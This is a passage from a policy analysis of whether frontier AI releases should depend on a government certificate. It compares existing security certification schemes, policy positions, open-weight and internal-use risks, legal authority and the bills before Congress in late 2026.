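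The validation queue could also slow the repair. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If a vendor began validating a new module in December 2026 and ABI Research's estimate of 18 to 30 months still held, its government customers would get a certified version between June 2028 and June 2029. Officials could shorten the wait by reviewing post-quantum modules first, or by letting agencies use a tested module while the final review continues. NIST tried something similar with interim validations in 2024, but according to Lawlor's presentation, this hadn't significantly reduced the wait.

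### What carries over to AI models

FIPS 140 validation would be too slow to be useful for frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to the public about eight weeks apart, and even FedRAMP's improved time of five weeks would have taken up most of that gap. A company's protection of its weights changes more slowly than its models do, so periodic assessments like those CMMC planned would suit it better. Automated checks like FedRAMP's could cover changes between assessments, such as a new employee gaining access to the storage system. Testing for jailbreak resistance is harder to automate because there are no agreed indicators of it.

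AI models also lack the precise specification that makes FIPS 140 testing reliable. No list gives the correct answer to every request, and a reply that is harmless when given to one user could help another prepare an attack. Common Criteria is a closer fit, since its evaluators check stated claims about a defined product. But a developer that wrote those claims itself, in a document called a security target, could leave out a weakly protected reseller or an older version still on sale. Common Criteria partly addresses this with protection profiles, which set requirements for a whole class of products. A profile for frontier models could make developers include every route by which customers reach the model. Officials would have to revise it often as new kinds of access appeared.

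CMMC's shortage of assessors is a less direct warning for frontier AI, because more than 100,000 companies needed the same check and only a handful develop frontier models. Cost also matters less, since a fee that hurts a small machine shop would be a tiny part of the budget for training a leading model. An AI scheme is more likely to have the kind of shortage FIPS 140 had, where everyone else had to wait for a few government specialists. If the government has to review every report, the size of CAISSI's staff will matter more than the number of private auditors.

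A flaw in a widely used cryptographic algorithm can take years to remove from banks, phones and government networks. An AI developer that hosts its own model can replace a faulty classifier for all its customers at once, though a developer that publishes its weights can't. A certificate should therefore allow emergency repairs immediately and require the assessor to test them afterwards. Otherwise developers would have to choose, as owners of validated cryptographic modules do, between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that isn't certified.

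The HAWK attack also affects how long an AI certificate should last. Besides being assessed itself, a frontier model can be used to find attacks that make earlier assessments obsolete. Government testers have already automated part of the search for jailbreaks, and a more capable model would probably do this better. If such a model appeared soon after a certificate was issued, a fixed expiry date would leave the certificate valid without new tests. An assessor could instead repeat the attack tests whenever a substantially stronger model became available, even if the certified model and its safeguards hadn't changed.

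## Should release depend on a government certificate?

If release depends on a certificate, a slow or mistaken assessment keeps a product off the market, when otherwise it might do little more than embarrass the developer. The main reason to accept that risk is that some harms are irreversible. For example, a fine after an engineered epidemic would do nothing for the people who had caught the disease.

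### Three positions

Demis Hassabis is the clearest current advocate of a mandatory certificate. In the last stage of his plan, every frontier model would have to pass a federally supervised body's tests before deployment in the American market. ARI and its co-signatories asked the Senate in September to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment, but didn't specify whether an official would have to approve each one. OpenAI was already advocating licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

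Anthropic (2026), in its June *Advanced AI Framework*, also wants binding rules, but not necessarily a certificate. Its proposed law would require large developers to test for four catastrophic risks, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and offers several options. In one, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers wouldn't need permission to release a model, so the agency might act only after a dangerous one was in use.

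The second position is voluntary review against published standards. The White House supports voluntary review but has kept its framework secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that five Democratic senators asked in August for a public framework and an explanation of how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. One of them, Mark Warner, also sponsors a bill that would make government access compulsory, so supporting published standards doesn't necessarily mean supporting voluntary review.

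OpenAI's position is closest to this one. Sam Altman told staff in June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the GPT-5.6 preview, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack*. In a memo that Axios quoted, he called this "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said it saw the preview as the strongest path to broader availability (Fortune, 2026). It therefore objected to officials choosing its customers, not to government tests.

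The third position is to let companies release models without prior review and hold them responsible afterwards. A House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, relies more on enforcement than on lawsuits. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model by its release date, and larger developers would undergo audits. Releases would not need approval, but the Commerce Secretary could stop a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

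Liability covers harms that no tester thought to look for, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If a model caused $500 billion of damage and its developer was worth $50 billion, the developer would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make it careful enough. Compulsory insurance would help, though insurers might struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. They could still lose their licences, but a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct to win damages from them.

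### How much would a 30-day review slow releases?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks apart. If a 30-day review began only when each model was finished, both would come out a month later, still about eight weeks apart. But for more than half of each eight-week cycle, customers would be using the old model while a better one was under review. Network defenders would also have to wait for the better model, unless they were among the trusted partners.

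Google DeepMind has moved faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. At that rate, on average, two or three of the company's models would be in a 30-day review at any time. Reviewers could save work by examining only the changes between similar models, but they would first have to establish that the changes were small.

If a developer has to wait when reviewers miss the deadline, a 30-day review can turn into a long queue like the one for cryptographic modules. If the developer may go ahead, the review is only as strict as the agency's staffing allows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests, under which the centre couldn't block a release and developers could proceed once a deadline passed. A compromise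 would be to let developers proceed after the deadline, but allow the agency one short extension if it had already found a specific problem.

A year of compulsory reviews would help show whether they justify delaying a release by a month. Supporters should doubt that they do if reviewers found nothing serious that developers' own tests had missed, while opponents should accept the delay if reviewers repeatedly found such problems and finished on time.

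### Do fixed costs favour large companies?

An audit costs roughly the same whether the developer is large or small, so it is a greater burden on a small one. Most proposals therefore exempt small developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would need an annual compliance audit only if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed auditor.

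Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. A company that had just reached the $1 billion threshold would be spending about $333 million a year, so a $1 million audit would be 0.3% of its annual spending and would be unlikely to decide whether it survives. A month's delay could hurt the company more if it has only one product, because it would have nothing else to sell while it waits.

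Large companies gain a bigger advantage from influencing the rules than from being able to afford audits more easily. In joint feedback on the draft White House framework, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development. The White House agreed, Campus Technology reports. The request may be reasonable, but smaller developers had no similar chance to make one. Publishing drafts for comment would reduce this advantage without weakening the review.

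Exemptions can also apply to dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act uses the same training threshold as California's law, 10^26 calculations, so it could leave out many Claude models too. Officials could raise the figure but not lower it. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25, combined with tests of company size, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

Both sides also cite competition with China. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump abandoned an earlier version of his executive order because such an order "gets in the way" of leading China. The five senators argued that unpredictable American restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models, which is a stronger argument against secret rules than against rules in general.

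Developers' behaviour near the thresholds would show whether the fixed costs of compliance protect incumbents. If several developers stopped growing just below a threshold, or sold themselves to larger rivals because of these costs, supporters should concede that the rules do protect incumbents. If new companies kept crossing the threshold and audits stayed well under 1% of their spending, opponents should drop the objection.

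### Could officials use certificates to punish or reward companies?

The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. It can also easily imagine officials secretly demanding control over a model's content as a condition of release, since the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". Both cases are hypothetical, but critics with very different politics also dislike unexplained intervention. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two opponents of heavy regulation, who warned that arbitrary export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models".

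A compulsory certificate could make it easier for officials to misuse their power to block models. An official could stop a release by not acting on the application, whereas an export control letter requires a signed document that a court or a journalist can examine. Automatic approval after a deadline would remove much of this power, but would also let through models that an understaffed agency hadn't finished testing.

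Supporters can reply that officials already have the power to block a model and that a good law would restrict it. In June 2026, the government blocked Fable 5 without any certification law. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order to stop a model would have to identify the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would get a copy within three days. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

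The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June directive, which cited a different danger: that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. An official who wanted to avoid the bill's safeguards could write a similar letter, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the restriction.

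Congress's audit agency could test the suspicion of favouritism by comparing models' classified scores with the delays their developers faced. Opponents of certification would have less reason to fear political misuse if the delays depended on the scores. But if the delays depended on the companies' relations with the White House, supporters should oppose letting the same officials withhold certificates.

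### Models that anyone can download

Certifying closed models can protect the public only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Epoch's figure is more relevant to the US review, which covers hacking, but an average gap may not hold for every dangerous skill.

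Suppose a closed model is ready on 1 January and an equally capable open one will appear on 1 July. A 30-day review gives defenders a head start on the public, and good safeguards may keep criminals from getting the model's most dangerous help until July. After that, criminals can download the open model and remove its safeguards. Continuing to refuse the closed model a certificate would then hurt its developer and honest users while hardly slowing down attackers. A refusal should therefore lapse, or at least be reviewed, when a comparable open model appears.

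A six-month delay is still worthwhile if defenders use the time. A bank can install many software patches in six months, but preparing for a biological attack takes much longer, so a short delay would help less against that danger.

The case for review before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. But the White House framework reportedly excludes them. An American law could require American developers to get a certificate before publishing weights, and could stop companies from selling services based on uncertified foreign models. It couldn't stop a Chinese company from posting weights abroad, or a hacker from downloading them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover modified copies of a banned model and later models trained largely on its output, but the orders would be very hard to enforce against anonymous users or foreign developers.

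A supporter of requiring certificates for closed models should lose confidence in the policy if open models came to trail closed ones in dangerous abilities by only a few weeks, or if defenders made little use of the extra time. An opponent should become more favorable to it if evidence showed that attackers rarely switch to open models, perhaps because running a large one is expensive or difficult.

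### Models that never leave the company

A certificate required only at release wouldn't cover incidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It might also increase the danger inside companies, because a developer that couldn't sell a model could keep using it to write code and do research.

Continuous supervision, with authority to halt a particular activity, suits the dangers of internal use better than requiring approval beforehand. It is hard to say when internal use starts, because researchers run unfinished versions throughout training, and a harmless version may become more capable within days. Requiring a certificate for every version would nearly stop development, and approving only the final one would come too late.

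Several proposals in Congress take that approach. Auditors licensed under the FRONTIER Act would also assess a very large developer's internal use of its models, and emergency orders could suspend development. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of their internal risks about every three months. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the bill after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*).

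A full count of serious incidents would help show how much a release certificate can achieve. If most involved unreleased models, supporters of the certificate should give priority to supervision inside companies. If most involved customers misusing released models, as officials feared with Fable 5, critics should accept that release is a sensible point for a check. No one can yet make this count from public records, because companies learn of internal incidents first and may not disclose them.

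### What law could support a mandatory certificate?

No existing federal statute clearly lets an agency require a certificate for every frontier model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports and foreigners' access, so a company that can check its users' nationality could still serve Americans without a certificate. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports about large training runs, but the power to collect information doesn't let the government forbid a release. Procurement rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

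An agency that tried to build a general scheme from these laws would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise powers of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A statute that plainly created the certificate would largely remove both objections. The agency would still have to explain its decisions, because courts can set aside arbitrary ones.

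The free-speech objection would remain even then. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but added that what the code does can affect how far the government may regulate it. It is unclear how much of this protection would extend to model weights, which are numbers that people can't read the way they read code. Publishing weights seems closer to publishing code than selling access to a hosted model is, so the objection may be strongest for open-weight models, where review before release is also most useful.

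If the First Amendment does apply, the design of the scheme matters a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law because it lacked safeguards such as a quick decision and prompt court review. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court rejected an ordinance that gave a mayor too much discretion over permits for newspaper racks. A certificate with a deadline and published tests of hacking ability would be much easier to defend than one that depended on "appropriate safeguards", and a condition about a model's political opinions would be very hard to defend.

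The FRONTIER Act could have trouble on this point. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and no court could review the facts behind it until a final order replaced it. The developer could request a hearing at which the Secretary would have to produce evidence, but the Secretary or someone he chose would run it. The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill the government could have imposed and lifted similar restrictions without a judge considering whether the bypass was dangerous. The bill does allow lawsuits claiming that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. Letting courts quickly pause a provisional order would barely hinder the government when the danger was real, because it could show a judge the evidence in private.

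A ruling that weights are mainly functional would remove much of the constitutional objection. If the courts treated publishing them as fully protected speech, supporters of certification would have to focus on hosted services, or on how companies develop and guard their models.

### Bills before Congress in late 2026

The bills in Congress range from compulsory government tests to enforcement after release. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarize two Senate bills. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators were also negotiating a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. That draft would let the government block unsafe models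 and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Undergo Energy Department tests of advanced systems | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release | Fines of at least $100,000 a day while the model is available |
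| FRONTIER Act | Publish a report by release; audits for larger developers | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation; emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to slow or shut down advanced systems | Emergency orders from Homeland Security |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Prove reasonable precautions on request | Power to block unsafe models |

The first two proposals are closest to a mandatory review, but compulsory access isn't a certificate unless an official must also find that the model meets stated criteria. Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would also create another copy of the weights for a foreign intelligence service to steal. Its minimum fine of $100,000 might not deter a large company. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would be about 2% of one day's revenue.

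The FRONTIER Act is more detailed, but its test of adequate protection is vague. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two honest auditors could reach very different estimates of both. Licensed auditors would propose their own methods for the Commerce Department to approve, so the actual standard would come later, in regulations and auditors' plans. An earlier House draft from June would have given the agency overseeing these auditors $100 million a year, according to IAPP, ten times what the Commerce Department's testing centre gets now.

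The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers, which would probably override much of California's and New York's laws. ARI and its co-signatories want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic would accept limits on state law only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its own framework.

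By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
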